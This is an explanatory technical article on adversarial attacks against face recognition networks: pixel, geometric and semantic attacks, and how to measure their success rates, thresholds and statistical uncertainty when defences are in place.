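# Measuring adversarial attacks on face recognition, with and without defences

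## Face recognition, adversarial faces and what a white-box attacker knows

Face recognition automatically matches a photographed face to a person. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments, and border agencies to compare travellers with their passports. Current systems use deep neural networks and rarely err on ordinary photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports a best accuracy above 99.8% on the usual test, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of news photographs.

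An adversarial face is a photograph altered so that a face recognition system fails to recognise the person in it or mistakes them for someone else. The picture may look untouched to a human viewer. The alteration can be faint noise across all the pixels, a displacement of the eyes and mouth, or a change of apparent age or lighting. Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the system gives the answer the attacker wants. This rate depends as much on the attack, what the attacker knows, and the rule that turns a photograph into a decision as it does on the face recognition model.

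### From photograph to decision

Suppose a traveller submits a photograph at a border gate. A face detector finds the face and draws a box round it. An alignment step then locates the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture until these points are in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite work in which alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet model from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors.

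What remains is a small crop of the face. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on 15 face models and two commercial services, use crops of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network $f$ maps the crop $x$ to an embedding, a vector $f(x)$ that represents the face. Training has arranged these vectors so that two photographs of one person lie close together and photographs of different people lie far apart. The gate compares the traveller's embedding with that of a reference image $x^r$, here the picture stored in the passport, by their squared distance:

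$$D(x, x^r) = \|f(x) - f(x^r)\|_2^2$$

The system declares two faces the same person if the squared Euclidean distance $D$ between their embeddings is below a threshold $\tau$. Other systems require the cosine similarity $s$ of the embeddings to be above a threshold. When the embeddings have length one, $D = 2 - 2s$, so the two rules are equivalent. For ArcFace, a widely used open model, Yang and colleagues set $\tau$ at 1.432, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.284. They fitted a threshold to each model on LFW, and different thresholds would change the attack success rates.

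The gate performs verification, which compares one photograph with one claimed identity. A police search through a watch list is identification, which compares one photograph with many. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) also distinguish closed-set from open-set systems in *FACESEC*. In a closed-set system, the training data contain every person the system will ever have to name, so the network can output one score per person, and identification becomes ordinary classification. An open-set system must handle people who were absent from training. It has no score for them, so it can only compare embeddings.

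Face recognition at a border gate or on a phone has to be open-set, since nobody retrains the network for each new customer, but much attack research uses classifiers. *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2018) moves facial landmarks to attack a classifier over a fixed list of people. The attack succeeds when another person's score exceeds the correct person's. Against an open-set system, an attack succeeds when a distance crosses a threshold chosen by the operator, so success rates from the two settings are not interchangeable.

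### Dodging and impersonation

In a dodging attack, the attacker wants the system not to match a person to their own enrolled image. Yang and colleagues start from two photographs of the same person, $x$ and $x^r$, and search near $x$ for the image whose embedding lies farthest from that of $x^r$:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon} D(x', x^r)$$

Impersonation starts from photographs of two different people and minimises the same distance:

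$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon} D(x', x^r)$$

The condition under each formula is the budget. With $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest do not change. For closed-set classifiers, Tong and colleagues replace the distance with the classification loss. The dodger raises the loss for the true identity, while the impersonator lowers it for the target identity.

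Under the strongest white-box attack that Yang and colleagues ran, impersonation needed a smaller median change than dodging for 14 of the 15 models, although they describe impersonation as generally harder. For ArcFace, the median root-mean-square change per pixel value was 0.64 for impersonation and 0.79 for dodging. The threshold is probably why impersonation needed less change. Embeddings of two strangers tend to lie nearly at right angles, which puts $D$ close to 2, not far above the threshold of 1.432.

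These attacks are digital, meaning that they alter the image file. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, distinguish them from physical attacks, in which the attacker wears printed glasses or stickers in front of the camera. A digital attack best fits what Dabouei and colleagues call passive recognition, where a person submits a photograph for enrolment and the altered file is stored in the database. Even there, a real attacker would need an alteration that survives detection, rotation and rescaling, which the usual experiment doesn't test. Yang and colleagues, for example, detect, align and crop the faces before attacking the crops, so their results measure only the network and the threshold.

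### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows both the model, including its weights, and the defence. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which describe how a small change in each pixel affects $D$. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence. A black-box attacker knows neither, and must either query the system or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers.

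Authors define "white-box" differently. Kilany and Mahfouz include the defence in what a white-box attacker knows. Dabouei and colleagues define the white-box scenario as full knowledge of the model and its predictions, and do not mention a defence. The difference doesn't matter for an undefended model, but once a defence is added, the definition determines what a success rate means.

Tong and colleagues measured how much knowledge is worth. They attacked classifiers over 100 people, with one test photograph per person, and gave the attacker nothing, the training data, the architecture, or both. One attack placed digital stickers on the cheeks and forehead. Against FaceNet it achieved dodging on 1% of the photographs with no knowledge, 1% with the training data, 92% with the architecture and 100% with both. More knowledge did not always help, though. A pixel attack on one ArcFace model reached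 87% with no knowledge and only 81% with the architecture. Without the architecture, the attacker had worked on an ensemble of four substitute models, which may simply have transferred better than one. (The gap is also just six photographs.)

Recent semantic attacks, which edit visible attributes of the face with a generative model, show a similar gap between white-box and transferred results. *StyleAT* (2026) reports the robust accuracy of seven undefended models, which is the share of attacked images or pairs they still get right. Under the DiffPrivate attack, one transformer model's robust accuracy on LFW was 49% in the white-box test. It was 90–97% when the attack images came from convolutional networks, which have a different architecture, so the transferred attacks alone would make the model look nearly safe.

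Few real attackers have white-box access. Kilany and Mahfouz note that developers seldom release their parameters, and *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) treats an attacker with no model, training data or queries as realistic. Evaluators still assume full knowledge, partly because secrecy is unreliable. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call the assumption conservative and realistic because an attacker with black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and transfer the result to the real target. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

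Tong and colleagues treat attacks with full knowledge as giving a lower bound on robustness. This holds only if the evaluator runs the most damaging attack that full knowledge permits. Carlini and Wagner treat any attack actually run as giving an upper bound, since a better attack may show that the model is less robust.

### The standard pixel attacks

Four pixel attacks recur in this literature. All come from image classification, where the attacker raises a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the right label. In the face versions below, which follow Yang and colleagues, the distance $D$ replaces the loss. The formulas are for dodging, where the attacker raises $D$; for impersonation, the attacker lowers it.

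Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(x, x^r))$$

Every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this crude step works because neural networks behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so changing each by one brightness level out of 255 ($\epsilon = 1/255$) shifts the output by about $148m$, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

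The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(x_t, x^r))\big)$$

After each step, clipping brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit. Because the attack computes a new gradient at each step, it can follow a curved path, while FGSM moves in a straight line. Kurakin and colleagues warn that neither method guarantees a misclassified image, and they call all the outputs "adversarial images", including those that are classified correctly.

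Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for any set of allowed changes, with a projection back into the set after each step. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five sample images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better adversarial examples than PGD. The conjecture has been influential, but the evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. On faces, Yang and colleagues found BIM and PGD so similar that they ran only BIM.

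FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a budget and push as far as it allows. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x')$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second is a penalty that reaches zero once the attack has succeeded, and a binary search looks for the smallest weight $c$ at which it still does. In the original attack the penalty uses logits, the raw class scores $Z$ that a classifier computes before it converts them into probabilities. With $t$ as the class the attacker wants,

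$$g(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\big)$$

Whether the penalty uses logits or probabilities can decide if an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tested both versions on the same digit classifier. For the hardest target classes, and with one way of keeping pixel values in range, the probability version succeeded in 18% of cases and the logit version in 100%. A probability close to zero hardly changes when the image changes slightly, so its gradient gives the search almost no guidance.

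An open-set face model has no classes and therefore no logits, so this penalty cannot even be written down for it. Yang and colleagues built a new one from the two things such a system does have, a distance and a threshold:

$$g(x') = \max(\tau - D(x', x^r),\; 0)$$

The C&W attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive while the system still matches the two faces. Once the distance between the faces passes the threshold, the penalty is zero and the attack minimises only the size of the change. On a face model with the common ResNet50 architecture, the median change that achieved dodging was 1.53 with FGSM, 0.86 with BIM and 0.79 with C&W. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have made the model look nearly twice as robust as testing with C&W.

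### When a defence lowers the success rate

Defences come in three families. Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Input transformations, such as compression or denoising, alter the image before recognition and are intended to destroy the perturbation. Detectors reject images they classify as attacked.

Dabouei and colleagues' two landmark-based attacks succeeded 99.86% and 99.96% of the time on undefended face recognition, and at least 53.59% of the time against the defences they tried. They take this as proof that the attacks are robust, but at the lowest rate the defence still stopped almost half of the attempts.

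A defence can lower an attack's success rate without making the system harder to fool. This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second classifier on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on distilled networks. The adversarial images still existed, and the older attacks had failed to find them. So if success falls from 99% to 55% after a defence is added, the system may have become harder to fool, or the attack may have become worse at finding the images that fool it.

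## How attack success is counted

A fall in attack success from 99% to 55% is meaningful only if both rates were calculated the same way. Two studies can run the same attack on the same photographs but report different rates because they exclude different pairs or use different thresholds.

### Which pairs are in the denominator

Take $N$ pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair attacked. For pair $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the system gives the right answer before the attack and 0 if it does not, and let $r_i$ record the same thing after the attack. In a dodging test the right answer is a match, and in an impersonation test it is no match. Yang and colleagues count success over all pairs:

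$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - r_i)$$

Robust accuracy is the remainder, $R = 1 - A_{\text{all}}$. Tong and colleagues and *StyleAT* convert between the two in the same way.

This count credits the attacker with the system's own mistakes. If a model cannot match two ordinary photographs of one person, it will usually fail on the attacked version as well, and the pair goes down as a success for an attack that had nothing left to do. The alternative is to count only the pairs that the system got right beforehand:

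$$A_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1 - r_i)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose a defended model matches 91 of 100 genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) without an attack, and 50 of them under a dodging attack. The attack's success rate over all pairs is 50%. Of the 91 pairs that matched at first, the attack stopped 41 from matching, so the conditional success rate is 41/91, or 45%.

For most undefended models the choice hardly matters. One ResNet in *StyleAT* matched 99.1% of clean pairs and 70.8% under a semantic attack, which makes 29.2% by one count and 28.6% by the other. Defended models often lose clean accuracy, and there the gap opens: the six adversarially trained models in RobFR have clean accuracies between 85.0% and 91.3%. (Those figures look like overall accuracy, with genuine pairs and pairs of strangers lumped together, so they can't stand in for the 91 in the example.)

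The conditional rate isolates the attack's effect, but it can make a poor model look less vulnerable than a better one. A model that matches 99 of 100 clean pairs and 50 under attack has a conditional rate of 49/99, or 49%. It therefore looks more vulnerable than the 91% model above, although it does equally well under attack and better without one. Reporting both clean accuracy and robust accuracy avoids this problem. A reader can calculate both success rates from them, provided the attack never corrects a mistake. Attacks occasionally do. In *StyleAT*, a transformer model's accuracy on LFW rose from 99.1% to 99.5% under the weakest DiffPrivate attack, a gain of one pair in 216.

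In an impersonation test, the two counts are nearly equal. The pairs the system got wrong before the attack are pairs of different people that it already matched. Their share is the false match rate, which is usually 1% or less.

An evaluation can also leave pairs out of the count without reporting it. *StyleAT* states that it used 156 pairs from VGG-Face, a second face collection, but its DiffPrivate percentages there are consistent with 155 pairs. One missing pair barely changes the success rate, but discarding every image on which the attack crashes, or in which the face detector no longer finds a face, could change it substantially.

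### From one budget to a curve

A success rate belongs to one budget. To avoid choosing one, Yang and colleagues also look for the minimum perturbation $\epsilon_i^*$, the smallest budget at which a given attack succeeds on pair $i$. They raise the budget until the attack works, then narrow the value down with ten steps of binary search. The median of these values over all pairs is their second measure. The third is the curve of success against budget, which follows from the same numbers:

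$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \epsilon_i^* \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The median is the budget at which this curve reaches 50%. If an attack never succeeds on some pairs, those pairs have no finite minimum budget, so the mean isn't finite either, but the median still is as long as they are fewer than half. Pairs that the system got wrong before the attack have a minimum budget of zero, so the curve for the model with 91% accuracy starts at 9%.

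Testing at only one attack budget can hide differences between models. In *StyleAT*, LightCNN and MagFace both fall to 28.7% robust accuracy on LFW under DiffPrivate's largest budget, but at two thirds of that budget MagFace still matches 74.5% of the pairs and LightCNN 62.0%.

The curve's accuracy also depends on the search. Binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget succeeds at every larger one. That holds for the best possible attack, since a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, but FGSM takes one full-length step, so it can overshoot and fail at a larger budget.

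### The threshold decides

Suppose a model wrongly matches 1 in 100 pairs of strangers at a similarity threshold of 0.20, and 1 in a million at 0.45. A dodging attack lowers the similarity between a traveller's photograph and the passport picture from 0.70 to 0.32. The attack fails if the passport gate uses the 0.20 threshold, because the two images still match, but it succeeds if the gate uses 0.45. The outcomes are reversed for impersonation, so a stranger whose similarity reaches 0.32 gets through at 0.20 but is stopped at 0.45.

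Raising the similarity threshold can only increase dodging success and reduce impersonation success. A dodging rate reported without a false match rate is almost impossible to interpret, because a loose enough threshold makes any model look hard to dodge.

Papers choose the match threshold in different ways. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each of their 15 models its best accuracy on LFW, so the false match rate may differ from model to model. Tong and colleagues set their open-set systems to a false match rate of 0.001, which they call a false acceptance rate. *StyleAT* uses a rate ten times higher, 0.01, and calls it a false positive rate.

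Tests of commercial systems allow far fewer false matches. ROC, a vendor of face recognition software, quotes its results on visa and border photographs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Face Recognition Technology Evaluation at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Neurotechnology, another vendor, quotes the same rate for visa photographs, at which its algorithm missed 0.32% of genuine pairs and the best competitor missed 0.06%. *StyleAT* uses a threshold that lets through 10,000 times as many strangers. With the same model and attacked images, a threshold set for one in a million would allow more dodging than the paper reports, or at least as much.

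Academic studies can't simply adopt the stricter rate. LFW's standard test list contains 3,000 pairs of different people, so a false match rate of 0.001 corresponds to only three false matches, and measuring a rate of one in a million would require many more pairs.

The false match rate at a given threshold also depends on the photographs being compared. NIST's *Annex 12*, part of a 2019 study of demographic differences, takes the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003 on police mugshots and applies it unchanged to every other comparison, to show how the rate differs between groups. Similarly, a threshold set to give a false match rate of 0.01 on LFW, as in *StyleAT*, may not give that rate on VGG-Face.

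### Why a defence needs a new threshold

Defences change the scores of ordinary photographs as well as attacked ones. For example, a defence might add 0.10 to every similarity score while the operator keeps the old threshold of 0.30. An attacked genuine pair that used to score 0.25 now scores 0.35 and matches again, so dodging success falls. But a pair of strangers that scored 0.22 now scores 0.32, so the system matches them too. The defence has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.20, without adding any protection. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.40, both the false match rate and the dodging rate return to their old values.

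Real defences shift scores less evenly, but the remedy is the same. The evaluator runs clean pairs through the complete defended system, including any compression or denoising, finds the threshold that gives the target false match rate, and keeps it fixed during the attack. The pairs have to be clean because an operator sets the threshold on ordinary traffic, without knowing which attack will come. They should also show different people from those in the test. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, chooses the threshold on a validation set that shares no identities with the test set.

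If the defended model separates people less well, the recalibrated threshold will reject more genuine pairs, and readers will see the loss in clean accuracy.

### Matching the victim without escaping oneself

In a closed-set classifier only one person can have the highest score, so a successful impersonation is always a successful dodge too. An open-set system can match one image to both the victim and the attacker. For example, if the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles, the vector halfway between them has a similarity of $\cos 45^\circ \approx 0.71$ to each, well above ArcFace's threshold of 0.284 in RobFR.

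Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, measured how often images altered to impersonate a victim also dodge, meaning that they no longer match the attacker. They altered LFW photographs using gradients from a small model called MobileFace, and set all thresholds at a false match rate of 0.001. On MobileFace, 99.2% of the images also dodged. On two unseen models, FaceNet and the 152-layer network IR152, only 18.2% and 2.2% did. Impersonation on unseen models succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. If that average covers the same two models, at least 15% of the images, on average, matched both the victim and the attacker.

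Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to the black-box setting, because a white-box attacker can make an image succeed at both impersonation and dodging. Their own results show that a white-box attack doesn't always do so. With a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image during the search, only 52.4% of the impersonation images made on IR152 also dodged IR152. The rate rose to 100% when they added a dodging term to the attack's objective, removed the smallest parts of the perturbation, and refilled the gaps with changes that favour dodging. The 52.4% therefore reflects the first attack's objective and is little evidence of how hard IR152 is to dodge.

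A criminal who wants to pass as someone else without matching their own record needs a single image to do both. Rates of 25.6% and 10% for the two outcomes aren't enough to calculate how often that happens, because the successful images may or may not overlap, so the share that achieves both has to be reported as a third figure. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) extends the idea to a set of people the image should match and a set it should not, so an attacker can seek a match with person B while avoiding one with person C.

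Pooling the two kinds of attack into one rate is even worse. Mahmoudifar found that attacks on pairs of strangers (impersonation) succeeded more often than attacks on genuine pairs (dodging). With equal numbers of each, a pooled rate of 60% could mean 60% for both, or 20% for dodging and 100% for impersonation. A reader who saw only the pooled rate could not tell that the second system would be useless for unlocking a phone.

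### How far chance can move the figure

Attacks are slow to compute, so test sets are small. On the 100 photographs that Tong and colleagues used, PGD with full knowledge of one classifier, VGGFace, succeeded 94 times. Another 100 faces would probably have given a slightly different number. The Wilson interval estimates how different. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ images, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

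$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 94 successes in 100 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 87.5% to 97.2%. It extends further below 94% than above it because the true rate has more room to be lower than higher. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a symmetric interval and fails at the extremes. For 100 successes in 100 trials, its interval has zero width, while Wilson's runs from 96.3% to 100%. Attack papers often report 100% rates. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* reports ten successes in ten trials for impersonating one random person with a photograph of Albert Einstein, a result compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

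*StyleAT* uses the bootstrap instead. It resamples the pairs with replacement 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies as the interval. For the undefended ResNet under the strongest setting of the paper's own attack, BoundStyle, robust accuracy on LFW was 39.5%, with an interval from 32.9% to 46.2%. The bootstrap also fails when accuracy is 0% or 100%. The same model matched all its clean VGG-Face pairs, and the paper reports an interval from 100.0% to 100.0%, whereas Wilson's formula would give a lower limit of 97.6% for 156 pairs.

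These intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If one person appears in many pairs, the test contains less information than its size suggests, and the intervals are too narrow. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from which faces were in the test. A weak attack run on a million faces can therefore have a very narrow interval and still understate how vulnerable the system is to a stronger attack.

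### Two attacks on the same faces

When two attacks run on the same photographs, comparing their confidence intervals wastes information. Some faces are easy or hard for both attacks, and these don't help to tell the attacks apart. McNemar's test uses only the faces on which exactly one attack succeeded. If the attacks are equally good, each is equally likely to have succeeded on any one of these faces.

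On the same VGGFace classifier, an attack that prints a colour grid on a face mask succeeded on all 100 photographs, including the six where PGD failed. If the two attacks were equally effective, the probability that all six differences would favour the same attack is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. The difference is therefore probably real, even though the Wilson intervals overlap (87.5–97.2% for PGD and 96.3–100% for the mask).

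The totals are usually not enough. When PGD reached 87% on an ArcFace model with no knowledge of the model and 81% with knowledge of its architecture, the test result depends on how the 13 and 19 failures overlap. The test gives a probability of 3% if the 13 photographs were all among the 19, and 38% if the two sets had no photograph in common. Publishing the outcome for each image would settle this and would take only one small file.

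The same reasoning applies to two defences tested on the same pairs. On VGG-Face, the intervals for the adversarially trained models in *StyleAT* overlap with those for the undefended models at every budget, and the paper concludes that the gain against BoundStyle "falls short of full statistical separation". Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict criterion, and a paired test might have found a difference.

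### The worst case for each image

A white-box attacker doesn't have to commit to one method. They can run several, check each result on their own copy of the system, and submit whichever image works. To measure this, an evaluator counts a pair as robust only if it survives every attack. With $r_{ij} = 1$ when the system is still right about pair $i$ under attack $j$:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j r_{ij}$$

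An image counts as broken if any attack, or any random restart of an attack, succeeds. Robust accuracy counted this way is at most the lowest robust accuracy under any single attack, and often well below it, because different attacks break different images. Averaging over attacks instead overstates robustness, since each weak attack added to the average makes the model look safer.

Separate success rates for two attacks still limit the possible values of worst-case accuracy, the share of pairs that survive both. At medium budgets on LFW, the undefended ResNet in *StyleAT* kept 70.8% robust accuracy under BoundStyle and 71.8% under DiffPrivate. Its worst-case accuracy was therefore between 42.6% and 70.8%, depending on how much the two attacks' successes overlapped. The adversarially trained version kept 84.3% and 86.6%, so its worst-case accuracy was between 70.8% and 84.3%. On these 216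 pairs, the defended model therefore did at least as well as the undefended one against an attacker free to choose between the two methods, whatever the overlap. The ranges at the largest budgets, 0% to 33.8% without the defence and 0% to 47.2% with it, are too wide to show which model did better.

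## Geometric and semantic attacks on undefended models

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes almost every pixel value, so a norm on pixel changes is very large, yet a viewer sees the same picture. Geometric attacks exploit this mismatch by moving parts of the image and resampling the pixels. Semantic attacks use a generative model to redraw the face. Both kinds often succeed on undefended models, but the published success rates come from very different tests, and the highest were not measured on a system like the border gate.

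### A displacement for every pixel

The landmark attacks on faces grew out of stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. For each pixel $i$ of the attacked image, at position $(u_i, v_i)$, stAdv chooses a displacement $(\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$. The pixel then takes its value from the displaced position in the original photograph. That position usually falls between pixels, so the attack mixes the four nearest ones, $N_i$, and gives closer ones more weight:

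$$x^{adv}_i = \sum_{q \in N_i} x_q \,\big(1 - |u_i + \Delta u_i - u_q|\big)\big(1 - |v_i + \Delta v_i - v_q|\big)$$

With $\Delta u_i = 0.3$ and $\Delta v_i = 0$, the new value is 70% of the old value at that position plus 30% of its neighbour's. This mixture changes gradually with the displacement, so a white-box attacker can compute how each displacement affects the model's output.

The attack minimises a sum of two terms. One is Carlini and Wagner's logit penalty, which rewards a misclassification. The other, with a weight of 0.05, penalises rough displacement fields:

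$$L_{flow} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here $q$ runs over the pixels next to $p$. The penalty depends on how differently neighbouring pixels move, not on how far they move. Sliding the whole image five pixels left therefore adds no penalty. If only one eye moves, the penalty arises only where the moving region stretches or squeezes its surroundings.

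Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, but not on faces. In the white-box setting, it succeeded on 99.95–100% of digits against three classifiers, and on 98.84% and 99.56% of the photographs against two others. They also showed 93 people a warped picture beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one in 47% of 2,740 judgements, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. These pictures were general photographs, and people may notice warping more easily in a face.

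### Moving 68 landmarks

For a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, stAdv has to find 25,088 numbers. Dabouei and colleagues cut this to 136 by displacing only facial landmarks, points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Their first attack is the fast landmark manipulation method (FLM).

A landmark detector finds 68 points: 17 along the jaw, 22 around the eyes and eyebrows, 9 on the nose and 20 around the mouth. The attack gives each point a displacement, initially zero. It then warps the photograph with a thin plate spline, a smooth mapping that moves every landmark exactly to its new position and bends the rest of the image as little as possible. The spline has $2(68 + 3) = 142$ parameters, found by solving linear equations built from the old and new landmark positions.

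The classifier scores the warped photograph, and the attack computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the landmark positions. The loss is

$$L = J(x^{adv}, c) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\Delta u_i^2 + \Delta v_i^2\big)$$

where $J$ is the classification loss for the correct person $c$, $k$ is 68, and $\lambda$ is 100. Unlike stAdv's penalty, the second term charges for the size of each movement. Every landmark coordinate then moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss:

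$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\Delta L)$$

The attack warps the original photograph again with the new displacements and repeats the step. This is the basic iterative method, except that it changes landmark coordinates instead of pixel values and uses a penalty instead of clipping.

Dabouei and colleagues justify the signed step by arguing that a face classifier's output is nearly linear in the landmark positions. As evidence, they varied eight features, such as the distance between the eyes and the size of the mouth, and found that the average probability of the correct person peaked at the natural geometry. This shows that the network is sensitive to geometry, but it doesn't support their claim of linearity, because a function isn't linear at its peak. They also chose photographs that the classifier had identified correctly, which makes a peak at the natural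 geometry more likely. The attack's success in an average of 2.8 steps is a better argument for the signed step.

### One scaling and one shift per region

Because FLM can push neighbouring landmarks in different directions, several steps can visibly distort the face. The second attack, grouped FLM (GFLM), divides the landmarks into five regions: jaw, nose, mouth, and each eye with its eyebrow. It takes the displacements from the signed step and replaces them, region by region, with the scaling and shift that fit them best. For one coordinate of a region with $n$ landmarks at positions $p_j$, average position $\bar p$ and displacements $\Delta_j$, least squares gives

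$$a = \frac{\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)(p_j + \Delta_j)}{\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2}, \qquad b = \bar p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \Delta_j$$

and each landmark moves to $a(p_j - \bar p) + b$. The number $a$ is the scale, and $b$ is the region's new centre.

Take three nose landmarks with horizontal positions −0.1, 0 and 0.1, on a scale where the image runs from −1 to 1. The signed steps have displaced them by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, to −0.08, 0.01 and 0.13. Their original average is 0, so

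$$a = \frac{(-0.1)(-0.08) + (0)(0.01) + (0.1)(0.13)}{0.01 + 0 + 0.01} = \frac{0.021}{0.02} = 1.05$$

and $b = (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03)/3 = 0.02$. GFLM therefore widens the nose by 5% and shifts it by 0.02, which puts the landmarks at −0.085, 0.02 and 0.125. The gaps between them are 0.105 on both sides, whereas FLM would have left gaps of 0.09 and 0.12 and a lopsided nose.

GFLM allows no rotation, since a face with a rotated mouth looks unnatural, and it keeps the two eyes at the same scale and height. Dabouei and colleagues considered these constraints enough to keep the face realistic, so they set $\lambda$ to zero and left the size of the movements unlimited.

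### The white-box results on faces

The target was a FaceNet classifier trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people. With all landmarks free to move, FLM had a success rate of 99.86% and GFLM 99.96%. The same researchers ran stAdv on the classifier, and it succeeded 99.18% of the time. FLM took an average of 0.126 seconds per image, GFLM 0.254 and stAdv 27.177.

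The attacks differed much more when they could move only one part of the face:

| Landmarks moved | FLM success | FLM steps (average) | GFLM success | GFLM steps (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 82.50% | 8.8 | 89.37% | 10.7 |
| Eyebrows | 61.92% | 9.6 | 79.45% | 21.1 |
| Eyes | 55.59% | 11.5 | 83.06% | 18.6 |
| Mouth | 49.27% | 10.4 | 77.13% | 20.2 |
| Jaw | 12.54% | 8.7 | 49.26% | 37.6 |
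| All | 99.86% | 2.8 | 99.96% | 5.2 |

The nose has the fewest landmarks of the five regions in GFLM and the jaw has almost twice as many, so the number of movable points doesn't explain the ranking. The network seems to depend more on the middle of the face than on its outline.

GFLM probably succeeds more often than FLM because FLM penalises large movements and GFLM doesn't. Its higher success is not a sign that grouping makes the search better. FLM could in principle find every warp that GFLM can, because any scaling and shift of a region is also a set of individual displacements. On the jaw, GFLM took four times as many steps, but the paper gives neither the step size nor the average displacement, so a reader can't tell how far the landmarks moved in either attack.

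FLM was about 215 times as fast as stAdv, but this comparison also needs care because the two attacks search for different things. FLM takes a few coarse steps and apparently stops when the classifier makes a mistake. stAdv searches for a smooth field that still fools the model, using L-BFGS, an optimiser that gradually estimates the loss surface's curvature.

Dabouei and colleagues don't report how many photographs they attacked to get the 99% rates, or whether they left out those the classifier already got wrong. If they attacked 1,000, the gap between FLM and stAdv would be about seven photographs. They also don't mention holding out any photographs, so the classifier may have seen the attacked images in training. That would probably make the attacks look weaker, because networks tend to be most confident on their training images.

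### What the classification test leaves open

An attack succeeds in this test if one of 10,574 other people outscores the correct one. Suppose a warped photograph of Ana has a similarity of 0.60 to Ana's passport picture and 0.62 to a picture of Bea. A classifier that picks the highest similarity identifies her as Bea, but a gate with a threshold of 0.30 still matches her to her own passport, so the dodging attack fails. The 99.96% is therefore not a dodging rate at any false match rate, and it isn't an impersonation rate because any wrong name counts as a success.

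In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) ran GFLM against verification systems as a baseline for their own attack, using LFW and thresholds that wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. Over 484,514 comparisons, dodging with GFLM succeeded in 23.34% of cases against FaceNet, 29.49% against SphereFace and 3.43% against ArcFace. Against two commercial systems, it succeeded in 8.89% and 5.05% of cases. Deb and colleagues conclude that leading face matchers are robust to geometric deformation.

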